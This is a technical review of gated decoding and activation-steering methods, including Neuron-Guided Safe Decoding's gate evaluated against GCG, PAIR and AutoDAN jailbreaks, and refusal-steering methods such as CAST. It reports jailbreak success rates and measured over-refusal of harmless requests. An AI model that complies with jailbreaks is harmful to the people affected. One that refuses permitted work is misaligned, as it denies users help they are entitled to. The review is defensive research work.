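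| Gate | Threshold | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 1.0 | 96% | 72% | 94% |
| Moving average | 0.75 | 16% | 30% | 12% |
| Moving average | 0.5 | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| Neuron | 1.0 | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Neuron | 0.75 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Neuron | 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The neuron's large advantage at a threshold of 1.0 probably has more to do with the scale of the threshold than with the quality of the gate. On GCG, the neuron allowed 4% of attacks, while the moving average allowed 96%, the same as no defence. The disagreement between the two models is always below 1, so a normalised average of it can't reach 1.0 and the gate would never open. The paper doesn't give the formula for its moving average, but a normalised one would produce this near-total failure.

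If the gate never opened, the replies should have matched those of the undefended model, and the differences in the row, two prompts on PAIR and four on AutoDAN, give a rough measure of noise. They must then have come from something other than the gate, perhaps the judge.

Until the neuron first fires, its total equals the moving average multiplied by its leak constant $\tau$, so equivalent thresholds differ by the same factor. If $\tau$ were 2, as in the worked run, a neuron with a threshold of 1.0 would first fire at the same token as a moving average with a threshold of 0.5. Those two rows are very close. Of the roughly 50 prompts in each set, the neuron let through 2, 4 and 1 (seven in total), and the moving average let through 0, 7 and 1 (eight in total). Shen and colleagues don't report $\tau$, so this match is only illustrative, but it shows that a change of scale could account for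 nearly all of the neuron's apparent advantage.

With both thresholds at 0.5, the remaining gap is mainly on PAIR, where one attack succeeded with the neuron and seven with the moving average. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of replies as independent, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. Both gates were tested on the same prompts, so a paired test could give a different answer, but it would need the result for each prompt. The gap may also partly reflect scale. At this threshold the neuron can fire on the first token, whereas a moving average with $\tau = 2$ that starts from zero would count only half of the disagreement there and would have to fire later. A delay of even one token can matter because the opening of a reply often determines whether the model refuses.

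Shen and colleagues also conclude that the neuron is robust to the choice of threshold, since its results barely change between 0.5 and 1.0. With $\tau = 2$, that range would correspond to thresholds of 0.25 to 0.5 for the moving average. They didn't test the moving average below 0.5, where it might be just as stable.

The experiment has two further limitations. It includes no prefilling tests, although prefilling is where the full method most clearly improves on SafeDecoding. It also doesn't report how often each gate opened or how much each one harmed ordinary answers. A gate that opens more often will usually look safer if it is tested only on attack prompts, and lowering the threshold did make all three gates safer. The neuron could still be the better gate if it achieved the same safety with fewer guided tokens, which is plausible because it resets after every firing. Shen and colleagues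 plot the gates over the first 150 tokens and describe the alternatives as too smooth and likely to keep the expert involved for too long. That is a good reason to measure the effect on answers, which the plot doesn't do.

The choice of disagreement measure seems to matter little. Replacing the L1 distance with cosine similarity or Jensen–Shannon divergence, two other ways to compare distributions, changed the results by at most two prompts per set. L1 was the fastest at 0.07 milliseconds per call and the slowest measure took 0.4 milliseconds, while generating a token took more than 50 milliseconds.

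### What the prompt rating adds

In the same experiment, the neuron without the rating allowed 4%, 8% and 2% of attacks on the three sets at a threshold of 1.0. The complete method, which includes the rating, allowed 4%, 6% and 2%. If the complete method used the same threshold, the rating prevented only one more attack, so its main benefit on these prompts must be to keep guidance weak when the request is harmless.

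Shen and colleagues give essentially this reason for including it. They found no fixed guidance strength that kept the model both safe and useful. They measured utility in that test with two of the benchmarks they later used to evaluate the complete method, so the chosen strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 may suit those benchmarks particularly well. But close tuning is unlikely, because the values are round and extreme.

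The weak setting also means that the neuron has little effect on ordinary questions, because the expert can change few tokens even if the gate is always open. The weak setting alone could explain why the method preserves maths ability better than Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, whose weakest initial setting is 0.3 for Llama-2 and 0.45 for Vicuna.

The remaining prompts are rated above 5. Refusal is still the right outcome for the harmful ones, though guiding more tokens may make the reply clumsier. A selective gate could prevent unnecessary refusals of harmless requests that only look dangerous, so tests of over-refusal are the best place to look for a benefit from the gate.

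### Costs to ordinary answers

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. FalseReject contains harmless requests that look malicious, and its score counts both full answers and safe partial ones. XSTest mixes harmless and harmful requests, and its error rate combines wrongful refusals with harmful compliance. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Method | GSM8K accuracy | FalseReject compliance | XSTest error |
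|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | No defence | 21.5 | 79.2 | 14.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 13.6 | 66.2 | 18.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding | 17.8 | 65.0 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | 81.5 | 22.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 69.1 | 11.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding | 78.8 | 16.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | No defence | 93.2 | 60.0 | 13.6 |
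| Qwen3-8B | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 93.3 | 46.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding | 93.3 | 45.1 | 15.8 |

The maths results for Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding are good. Llama-3 lost 2.7 points, against 12.4 under Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, and Qwen3 lost nothing. Vicuna lost 3.7 points, about a sixth of its correct answers. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, a judge model compared each method's answers with SafeDecoding's. After a correction for length, Llama-3's win rate was 63.49% with no defence, 56.79% under Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding and 37.00% under Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding.

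Shen and colleagues' method reduced compliance with harmless FalseReject prompts by 14.2 points on Vicuna, 5.5 on Llama-3 and 14.9 on Qwen3, compared with the undefended models. The first two results contradict their claim that the method works on Vicuna and Llama-3 "without increasing false rejection". On Qwen3, they call the differences between defences marginal. Their claim is more defensible as a comparison with some other defences. On Llama-3, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding and Self-Reminder made more errors on XSTest than their method did, although SafeDecoding made fewer and answered more of the FalseReject prompts.

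The XSTest figures may understate the rise in wrongful refusals, because better handling of harmful requests can offset new refusals of harmless ones in the combined score. Harmless requests make up 250 of the 450 in that score. Llama-3's total error rose by 6.2 points under the defence, so if it didn't comply with more harmful requests, its rate of wrongful refusals rose by at least 11 points.

These results are little evidence that the neuron prevents unnecessary refusals. On FalseReject, Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding complied slightly less often than Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding on Vicuna and Qwen3, even though Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding never switches its guidance off. Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding complied more often on Llama-3, but its weaker setting for low-rated prompts could also explain that.

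### Speed

Shen and colleagues measured speed on 25 PAIR prompts and 25 ordinary requests. Their method generated 17.77 tokens per second, 4% more than the 17.04 of Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding. The time spent on the expert's intervention, including building candidate sets and updating the neuron, fell from 31.64 seconds to 5.45. They credit the gate with letting the expert intervene only when necessary.

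The expert still runs at every token, so the gate saves only the work of combining the two models' predictions. The two methods used almost the same amount of memory, as expected, since both keep a target and an expert loaded.

The speed comparison also conflicts with the earlier paper. Wang, Zhu and Cheng found that speculative sampling reduced the time per token to 0.92 of the undefended model's on Vicuna and 0.71 on Llama-2-13B. Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding has no such saving, so it should be slower than the undefended model on the same hardware and software. It could be faster than Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding only if the older method lost most or all of its reported speed advantage in the new test. Shen and colleagues don't report the undefended model's speed, which would have made this easier to check.

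### Controls that would isolate the neuron

The most useful missing control is a gate that fires at random, at the same rate as the neuron on each prompt. Steering research already uses such controls. A random gate could do well because a single guided token can start a refusal. Suppose the neuron fires on 30% of the tokens in a reply to an attack. A random gate firing at that rate would leave all of the first ten tokens unguided in only about 3% of replies. To show that the neuron's timing matters, an experiment would have to find that the neuron improves safety more than this gate does, or improves it equally with less damage to harmless answers.

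A second control would keep the prompt rating but let the expert guide every token. If safety, maths and over-refusal results stayed the same, the neuron would add nothing measurable on these benchmarks. If maths got worse or refusals increased, that would be evidence that selective guidance helps.

The rating could also work without an expert, by making the target refuse whenever the score exceeds 5. This might stop many of the prefilling attacks, since the underlying requests are openly harmful and the target rates them before the reply begins. It might do worse on disguised requests. When Xu and colleagues used SafeDecoding's expert to classify prompts, 70% of AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna still succeeded, compared with none when the same expert guided the opening tokens. Their classifier differs from Shen and colleagues' rating, which uses the target and a detailed set of instructions, so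 this result doesn't predict how well the rating would work alone, but it is a reason to test it.

A trained classifier would be another natural comparison. Shen and colleagues preferred a neuron because, they argue, a lightweight classifier ignores earlier context, needs expensive labels for individual tokens and transfers poorly between models. The neuron does need no labels. The context objection is weaker for a classifier that reads a transformer's hidden state, because attention has already brought in information from earlier tokens. Their gate experiment doesn't include either kind of classifier.

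Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method mainly on controlled safety benchmarks and that its performance on open-ended or longer tasks is unclear. They also note that differences in tokenisation limit transfer between model families, so Llama and Qwen targets need separate experts. They didn't compare the method with SecDecoding, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, which uses a signal more specific to safety training. The paper is a preprint, and no independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

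## How can a gate between two models be learned?

The neuron in Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding fires when two models have disagreed enough, but disagreement doesn't show which one to trust. A gate can learn from examples which model to trust, if one of them tends to be right in recognisable kinds of context. The simplest such gate is a single logistic unit, which predates today's large language models.

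### A switch between writing and copying

A summariser that can write only words from a fixed vocabulary can't reproduce an unusual name. See and colleagues (2017), in *Get To The Point*, gave their summariser a way around this. At each step, their pointer-generator network can generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source text. A logistic unit sets the balance between the two:

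$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_h\cdot h^* + w_s\cdot s + w_x\cdot x + b).$$

The vector $h^*$ summarises the parts of the source that the network is attending to, $s$ is the state of the part that writes the summary, and $x$ is that part's current input. Training sets the weights and the constant $b$. With $g = 1 - p_{\text{gen}}$ as the weight on copying, the probability of a word $w$ is

$$P(w) = P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + g\,\big(P_{\text{copy}}(w) - P_{\text{vocab}}(w)\big),$$

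where $P_{\text{copy}}(w)$ adds up the attention on every place where $w$ occurs in the source. Suppose a surname is missing from the vocabulary but attracts 0.7 of the attention. With $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.4$, its probability is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, where a fixed vocabulary would have given it zero. This is the mixing formula for guided generation with $\alpha = 1$, except that the "expert" is a pattern of attention inside the same network.

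The unit learns when to copy without labels for that choice. Training raises the total probability $P(w)$ of each word in a reference summary, and the unit moves toward whichever option, copying or generating, made that word more likely. In the terms of *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), the choice is a latent variable, meaning that it never appears in the data, and the formula for $P(w)$ sums over both of its values. One could instead label the choice by assuming that every summary word found in the source was copied. That assumption is doubtful for a word like "the", which the network could as easily have generated.

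The unit is trained on reference summaries, but in use it receives the network's own output, so its average value may differ between the two. For instance, after copying two words of a phrase, the network may be in a state that favours copying a third. A gate between two language models can have the same problem if it is trained only on reference text.

### Co-LLM

Co-LLM applies the pointer-generator's idea to two complete language models. Shen, Lang and colleagues (a different group from the Shen and colleagues behind Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding) fine-tune a small target model and let it defer to an expert model for individual tokens. The expert is usually larger or more specialised, such as Llemma for maths or Meditron for medicine, and supplies knowledge that the target lacks.

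A hidden variable $Z_t$ is 1 if the expert generates token $t$ and 0 if the target does. The gate uses the target's last hidden state, $h_t$, to estimate the probability that $Z_t = 1$ as $g = \sigma(\theta\cdot h_t)$. For Llama-7B, $\theta$ has 4,096 weights.

Let $p_b$ be the probability that the target gives to the next token of the reference answer, and $p_a$ the expert's. (The letters stand for "base" and "assistant", the paper's names for the two models.) Summing over both possible writers gives the marginal likelihood

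$$p = (1-g)\,p_b + g\,p_a,$$

and training minimises $-\log p$ over the tokens of the answer. Only the expert's probability for the reference token enters this formula, so the expert can stay frozen or run on someone else's server. The target's weights, by contrast, change along with $\theta$.

### What the gradient does

Write $u = \theta\cdot h_t$ for the gate's logit, the number that goes into the sigmoid. Since $\partial p/\partial g = p_a - p_b$ and $\partial g/\partial u = g(1-g)$,

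$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial u} = \frac{g(1-g)(p_a-p_b)}{p} = r - g, \qquad r = \frac{g\,p_a}{(1-g)\,p_b + g\,p_a}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $r$ is the probability that the expert generated the token, given that it was the reference token. The gate $g$ is the estimate of this probability before the token is known, $r$ is the estimate afterward, and training moves $g$ toward $r$. With $g = 0.5$, $p_b = 0.1$ and $p_a = 0.6$, the total probability is 0.35 and $r = 0.3/0.35 = 0.857$. The gradient is $r - g = 0.357$, so a step of size 1 would raise the logit by 0.357.

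Logistic regression has the same gradient, with a fixed label in place of $r$. In Co-LLM, $r$ is effectively a soft label that changes as the gate and the target change. If both models give the reference token the same probability, then $r = g$ and the gradient is zero. The gradient is also small when the gate is nearly closed. At $g = 0.01$, the same two probabilities give a gradient of only 0.047.

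The target receives its usual training signal multiplied by $1 - r$, which is 0.143 in the example. It therefore learns less from tokens that the gate assigns to the expert, which can lock in an early split of tokens between the two models, whether good or bad. That may be why Shen, Lang and colleagues found that the starting value of $\theta$ mattered. They first label a token 1 if the expert's top choice matches the reference and the target's doesn't, and 0 otherwise. They fit $\theta$ to these labels with the target frozen, then switch to the marginal likelihood and let the assignments change.

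### From a probability to a switch

Training mixes the two models, but decoding uses a hard gate that opens when $g$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$. The gate depends only on the target's hidden state, so unlike in Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding, the expert doesn't have to run at every token.

To find $\eta$, the researchers let the target answer a few validation problems, sort the resulting values of $g$, and try a threshold at every tenth percentile. The best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.80 across datasets and pairs of models, so $g$ evidently can't be used directly as the probability that the expert should write. The low thresholds may occur because the target trains on the same reference answers for two epochs. It then predicts those answers better than it predicts new text, so the gate learns to call the expert too rarely.

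The validation sets were small, with 50 problems for GSM8K, 60 for MATH (competition problems) and 20 for BioASQ (biomedical questions). For AlpacaEval, the researchers used 24 prompts from a different benchmark.

### Does the learned gate help?

The table shows results with Llama-7B as the target and an untuned Llama-70B as the expert. AlpacaEval figures are win rates against an older model, and the BioASQ column averages scores on four kinds of question. Proxy Tuning, which has no gate, adds the difference between the logits of a tuned and an untuned small model to a large model's logits.

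| Method | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned target alone | 69.3 | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| Coin flip between models | 46.3 | 17.0 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| More confident model writes | 64.1 | 38.0 | 8.1 | 35.6 |
| Gate trained on fixed labels | 56.7 | 40.0 | 12.3 | 33.7 |
| Co-LLM, expert switched off | 70.6 | 33.0 | 6.4 | 32.2 |
| Co-LLM | 71.9 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 |
| Proxy Tuning | 72.3 | 52.5 | 17.3 | 38.1 |
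| Fine-tuned Llama-70B | 78.6 | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 |

Switching the expert off removes the gain, so the improvement doesn't come from a better target model. On GSM8K, the expert wrote only about a tenth of the tokens. Co-LLM solved 90 of the 200 test problems and the fine-tuned target solved 69, a difference that probably isn't due to chance. The evidence from MATH is stronger, since Co-LLM solved about 113 of 750 problems, compared with 57 for the target.

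The coin flip is a weak control on GSM8K because it gives the expert half of the tokens, five times as many as Co-LLM does. The untuned expert scores only 13.5% on GSM8K by itself, so a random gate that uses it this often would probably do badly. On MATH, Co-LLM gave the expert about 60% of the tokens, close to the coin flip's half, and scored 15.1% against the coin flip's 6.1%. This is the paper's most closely matched comparison, and it is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters.

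The comparison with fixed labels also needs care. These are the labels Co-LLM uses for initialisation, but here they never change. On GSM8K and BioASQ, the threshold search for this gate left the expert practically unused. Its 40.0% on GSM8K is therefore essentially the score of a target writing alone, yet an ordinary fine-tuned target scored 34.5%. A gap that large between two solo models shows how noisy a 200-problem test can be. The comparison does show that the gate learned from fixed labels wasn't worth using on two of the four tasks.

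Proxy Tuning did better than Co-LLM on all four tasks, but it runs the large model and two small ones at every token. It also depends on the models having similar training. With Llemma-34B as the large model and Llama-7B as the small one, it scored 30.0% on GSM8K, while Co-LLM with the same expert scored 43.5%.

Co-LLM with Llemma-34B also reached 24.5% on MATH, far above either model alone (7.6% for the fine-tuned target and 6.3% for Llemma). Llemma had more mathematical knowledge but hadn't learned to answer in the expected form. Fine-tuning the smaller Llemma-7B on the task teaches it that form directly and gives nearly the same scores, 43.5% on GSM8K and 23.5% on MATH. In the MATH runs, the larger Llemma wrote about 80% of the tokens, so the gate worked more like a way to correct the expert's output than a way to consult the expert occasionally.

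A learned gate can also lower performance. With Meditron-7B as the expert, the BioASQ average was 31.4%, below the 33.0% of the fine-tuned target alone. The threshold search could have closed the gate, but it used only 20 questions. Even a single bad token can spoil the rest of the output, because Co-LLM cannot go back and correct it. In one sample recipe, a mistake by the expert sent the text into a loop of "1 cup chopped" ingredients.

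### When the better next token is the wrong one

Co-LLM trains its gate to switch models when doing so makes the next reference token more likely. The quality of the finished answer would be a more natural criterion, and the two can conflict.

Suppose a small target model is solving an equation, and the reference solution continues with "So", which begins a step that does two things at once. The target gives "So" a probability of 0.1 and ranks "First" highest, while the expert gives "So" a probability of 0.6 and ranks it highest. The likelihood objective opens the gate, raising its logit by 0.357 if $g$ was 0.5. A label based on the models' top choices also favours the expert. But suppose the target then has to finish the solution, and succeeds 60% of the time after "First" and 30% after "So". The gate should then have stayed closed, judged by the final answer.

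Training on final answers takes a lot of compute, because each alternative token requires generating at least one complete solution, and each solution provides only a single right-or-wrong label. *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier compromises. R2R has the large model continue from each model's preferred token, then uses a verifier to check whether the small model's token changed the line of reasoning. AlphaRouter trains its switch on final rewards, using tree search to explore the choices.

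*Select to Think*, by Ye and colleagues, changes what happens after the gate opens. A 32-billion-parameter expert ranks eight candidate tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter target, and the highest-ranked one is added to the text. The gate opens at the 1% of tokens where the two models' distributions differ most, measured by KL divergence. At those points, the expert's most probable token was also the target's most probable token only 30% of the time, but it was among the eight candidates 95% of the time. Limiting the expert to these candidates did not lower the average score on four maths benchmarks, which was 55.8%, compared with 55.7% when the expert wrote the token freely.

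Ye and colleagues then trained the target to imitate the expert's ranking so that it could run without the expert. The target's average maths score rose from 36.9% to 45.8%, about the level of a vote among eight answers (43.7%). The version that keeps the expert is more accurate, but it took 40.5 seconds per MATH problem, while the large model alone took 31.9.

*Select to Think* still trains on the expert's own preference, which might not suit a weaker model. Li and colleagues try to measure whether the target model can use a token. During training, whenever the target gets stuck, the expert writes a complete solution, which they keep only if the final answer is correct. They replace its first token with each candidate in turn and measure the probability that the frozen target assigns to the next 64 tokens. A small reranker learns to predict these scores from the text so far and the candidate,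 because the correct solution won't be available at inference.

With Qwen3-1.7B as the target and Qwen3-32B as the expert, FutureBridge averaged 50.4% on five maths benchmarks. The target alone scored 37.3%, and *Select to Think* scored 49.1% with the same trigger and number of interventions. A reranker of the same design scored 46.7% when it learned the expert's preference instead. Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered the average by 4.3 points, and shuffling the solution's tokens lowered it by 7.2.

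These results support the idea that the expert's top-ranked token can be the wrong one to take, but they don't establish how to find the right one. When FutureBridge's candidates include the expert's top choices, choosing by the expert's ranking amounts to taking its top token, which scored 47.2%. Applying the expert's ranking only to tokens that the target already ranks high, as *Select to Think* does, scored 49.1%. FutureBridge's own reranker scored only 47.9% on the target's candidates, so the expert's live ranking worked better there than the learned score. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with older Qwen models, however, restricting the choice to the target's candidates made almost no difference.

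The learned score is also biased, because the 64 tokens were written to follow the expert's choice. They may fit badly after a word like "First", even if that word would help the target most. Li and colleagues checked for this by letting the target finish from different candidates. Their reranker predicted which of two candidates would do better 7.1 percentage points more often than the expert's probabilities did, so the score contains useful information despite the bias.

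### Why choosing between experts can fail

A token's value depends on which model writes the rest of the answer, and this is also a problem for a gate that only chooses between experts. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* that such a gate loses at most $T\Delta$ in value over $T$ tokens if it always finds an expert whose next token is within $\Delta$ of the best possible value. This requires such an expert to exist after every possible beginning of an answer, including text that no good writer would produce and that training data may never contain.

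If the condition holds only for good beginnings, the router can fail badly, even when some sequence of experts would produce a nearly perfect answer. The proof constructs a task in which all the experts' choices look equally good during the first half, but only one sequence of choices leads to a second half that the experts can handle. With three experts and a 20-token answer, that is one sequence out of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. After any other sequence, an ideal writer could still recover, but the experts can't. A router that has learned only how well the ideal writer would do from each point therefore can't distinguish the right sequence from the others during the first half.

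This is a worst case, and real text is unlikely to be this difficult. The theorem also restricts the information available to the router. A router trained on the results of actual sequences of experts could in principle learn which sequences succeed, though training would require trying a great many of them.

A method called Collab judges each token by how well the same expert would finish the answer alone, which doesn't help. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, one expert is right for the first third of an answer and another for the rest. Alone, the second expert earns twice as much reward as the first, so Collab chooses it from the start and loses the reward for the first third.

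Under greedy decoding, a router that only chooses between fixed experts can't produce a token that none of them ranks first. FusionRoute removes this limit by making the router a language model that also contributes to the text. At each token, the router picks one expert and adds its own log-probabilities to that expert's, which multiplies the two sets of probabilities. If the expert gives a wrong token 0.6 and the right one 0.3, while the router gives them 0.2 and 0.7, the products are 0.12 and 0.21, so the combination ranks the right token above the wrong one.

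Xiong and colleagues train the router in two stages. First, the router learns from reference answers which experts to select. They train it only on tokens where the experts' top choices differ, because they found that the many easy tokens would otherwise dominate. The router then learns from pairs of better and worse answers how to correct the experts' probabilities.

The full system averaged 56.6% on five benchmarks with three Llama-3 models specialised in maths, code and following instructions, compared with 52.2% for selection alone. With smaller Gemma-2 models, the averages were 42.6% and 38.4%. However, the two versions also differ in training, because the selection-only version uses the router from before the second stage. A single model that went through both stages and used no experts scored 53.6% with Llama-3 and 39.4% with Gemma-2, better than selection alone in both cases.

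Switching at every token may not have been necessary on these benchmarks. Sending each whole benchmark to the specialist that scored best on it would have averaged 58.2% for Llama-3 and 44.6% for Gemma-2, both higher than FusionRoute. These averages are somewhat optimistic because the specialists are chosen using the test scores, but the benchmarks are so different that a simple classifier could probably tell most of them apart. With Llama-3, FusionRoute scored 82% on GSM8K and the maths specialist scored 86%, which contradicts the paper's claim that FusionRoute matches or exceeds the specialists in their own fields.

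### What a larger router buys

The newer systems have many more trainable parts than a single unit, but the mechanism that decides when to switch is still small. FusionRoute computes one weighted sum of the hidden state for each expert. The standalone version of *Select to Think* triggers on a lightweight projection of the hidden state. FutureBridge uses a fixed threshold instead of a learned trigger. It triggers help when the target's uncertainty over its top 64 tokens exceeds that threshold, up to eight times per problem.

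Most of the added parameters are used to choose which token to write. Ye and colleagues found that training only the output head was too weak for this task, and they trained 74.3 million parameters in the 1.5-billion-parameter target instead. FutureBridge's reranker is a copy of the target fine-tuned with LoRA. It scores about 13 candidates at each intervention, which makes the method 3.8% slower than *Select to Think*. FusionRoute adds a whole language model, which runs at every token alongside the chosen expert.

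None of these papers reports a direct test of gate size, which would replace the single unit with a larger network and keep the two models and the training objective the same. Co-LLM's gate also depends on more than the unit's 4,096 weights, because training changed the hidden state that the unit reads. Co-LLM doesn't report results with the target model frozen throughout, which would show how much one unit can do with the features a model already has.

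## Can a learned scalar decide when to steer a model's hidden state?

With a single model and a steering vector, the gate has to decide whether to apply the vector at the next token. The simplest policy is to apply it every time, but most text doesn't need steering. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to a small Qwen chat model. The model then refused to write a story glorifying suicide, as intended, but it also refused to name two countries that use the euro.

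Constant steering also makes the writing worse. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity at every token, its replies to ordinary instructions became more repetitive. Their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 23.0 to 41.2.

A gate computed from the hidden state can avoid some of this damage:

$$\tilde h = h + g(h)\,c\,v.$$

As before, $v$ is the steering vector and $c$ is the dose. The function $g$ can be a threshold found by search, a classifier of hidden states, or a unit trained on the text that the steered model should produce.

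### A threshold on similarity

Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST, is the method that Lee and colleagues propose. It stores a second vector $q$, the condition vector, which helps to separate one kind of prompt from the rest. The gate compares the hidden state with its own projection onto $q$:

$$g(h) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_q h) > \theta, \qquad g(h) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

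Here "sim" is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Working it out gives $|q\cdot h| / (|q||h|)$, the cosine between $h$ and $q$ without its sign. The gate therefore measures how closely the hidden state lies along the line through $q$, but not which way it points. (In practice the researchers apply a tanh function to the projection first. This changes the numbers but still gives $h$ and $-h$ the same score.)

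The gate can also open when the similarity falls below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the threshold was 0.048 at layer 7, so the gate treated prompts as harmful when they were less aligned with the "harmful" direction. A grid search chose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison that best separated the training prompts, so the vector's name is weak evidence of what it represents.

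CAST uses no gradient training. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The condition vector is the direction along which these examples vary most, and it has one number for each dimension of the hidden state (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B). Once the condition is met, steering stays on for all later tokens, so the gate mostly operates per prompt.

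On three of the models tested, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 90.7% (Qwen 1.5 Chat), from 53.1% to 86.2% (OLMo SFT) and from 19.3% to 83.3% (Hermes 2 Pro). Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 2.2 points.

This was a fairly easy test for the gate. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless training prompts, and the harmful ones came from Sorry-Bench, whose 45 categories had also shaped the training set. The result is weak evidence of how the gate would handle harmless requests that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest. Another experiment gives a hint of where the method would struggle. Lee and colleagues used a reversed gate to make a model refuse everything outside one subject. This worked better the more the subject differed in meaning from the others, so it worked well for hate speech and less well for legal opinions.

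### A classifier as a soft gate

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the threshold with a logistic unit at each steered layer. Their method, DSAS, moves the activation part of the way from its original value to its steered value. If steering simply adds $c\,v$, this reduces to the gated form above with

$$g_\ell(h) = \sigma(\theta_\ell\cdot h + b_\ell).$$

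The unit learns to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones. (Another 32 non-toxic sentences help to set the steering direction.) With thousands of dimensions and only 64 examples, a classifier could separate the training sentences perfectly by fitting noise. The researchers therefore use principal component analysis to reduce each activation to five numbers before fitting the unit. This leaves six trained parameters per layer: five weights and a constant. After training, they combine the reduction and the unit into one step, so computing the gate takes one weighted sum per token.

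Nobody has labels for which word makes a sentence toxic, so the unit trains on the average activation of each sentence. In use, it has to score single tokens that earlier layers have already steered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that scoring already steered activations does little harm, because an activation that earlier layers have moved away from toxicity gets a lower score and is steered less.

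The table shows toxicity scores, in per cent, on prompts designed to draw toxic replies. Each method uses the dose that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, by more than 3%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant steering | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
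| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Constant steering with the DSAS gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

The gate helps largely because it allows stronger steering with tolerable side effects. In a demonstration with harmless content, the researchers steered a model away from bananas. Under a constant push, the model followed the opening of a fairy tale with a passage about computer code. With the gate and twice the strength, it continued the fairy tale and still avoided bananas when the prompt was about them.

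DSAS also lowered toxicity when paired with two other steering methods, on all three models. But its lead over CAST is less certain than it looks in the table, because on Qwen2.5-7B both of those pairings remained more toxic than CAST (13.8% and 12.8%, against 11.1%). CAST did far worse than constant steering on Gemma-2-2B, so a gate can make results worse overall if it stays closed on text that needs steering.

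### Training the gate on the output

CAST and DSAS learn to recognise a kind of text, and someone then assumes that recognising it is the same as knowing when to steer. CLAS, a method that Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains the gate on what the model should write. At each layer it computes

$$a_\ell = w_\ell\cdot h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad \tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + a_\ell\,v_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is both the gate and the dose. Training adjusts only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to make the next token more probable in example answers that show the desired behaviour. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this comes to 131,104 trained parameters for each behaviour.

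An extension of CLAS, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, adds a penalty because the gates otherwise tend to shrink toward zero:

$$\mathcal L = \text{next-token loss} + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{\ell,t}\,(a_{\ell,t} - a_*)^2.$$

The target $a_*$ is the constant strength that worked best for that model. The shrinking probably happens because, during training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text. If half of a Japanese answer is already there, the model needs little steering to continue it, whereas in use the gate has to get the model to start writing in Japanese.

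A version of DSAS that trained the gates together with the steering had the opposite problem. The loss rewarded only changes to toxic examples, so the gates opened almost fully for every input. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fixed this by penalising any change to neutral sentences. In both cases, the main loss trained the gate either to open or to stay shut, and a second term had to train the other behaviour. In the CLAS extension, that term pulls the gate toward a constant found by search, and removing it lowered the scores substantially. It seems fair to think of this gate as a learned correction to a constant steering strength.

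The researchers tested CLAS on nine instruction-tuned models, with nine languages and 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or humorous writing. Their score combines success at the behaviour with the relevance of the answer. CLAS scored 1.3 to 21.9 points higher than constant steering across all nine models, and it scored higher than a plain written instruction on seven of them.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from adapting to the context, because CLAS can also learn a different strength for each layer, while the constant method uses the same strength at every layer. Comparing CLAS with a version that trains only the constants $b_\ell$, which has a fixed strength for each layer and no gate, would separate the two effects.

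Combining a language with a behaviour shows more clearly that the gates depend on the states they were trained on. Over 126 such pairs, constant steering averaged 49.6% and a written instruction 72.4%. Two CLAS gates trained separately averaged 64.8%, while gates trained together, with both pushes active, averaged 82.5%. Each separately trained gate received hidden states that the other had already moved, and such states were absent from its training.

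The gates also lowered accuracy on general knowledge less than constant steering did. Across four benchmarks, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with CLAS steering one behaviour, and 62.3% with constant steering of one behaviour. When two behaviours were steered at once, accuracy was 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant steering.

### A gate for each coordinate

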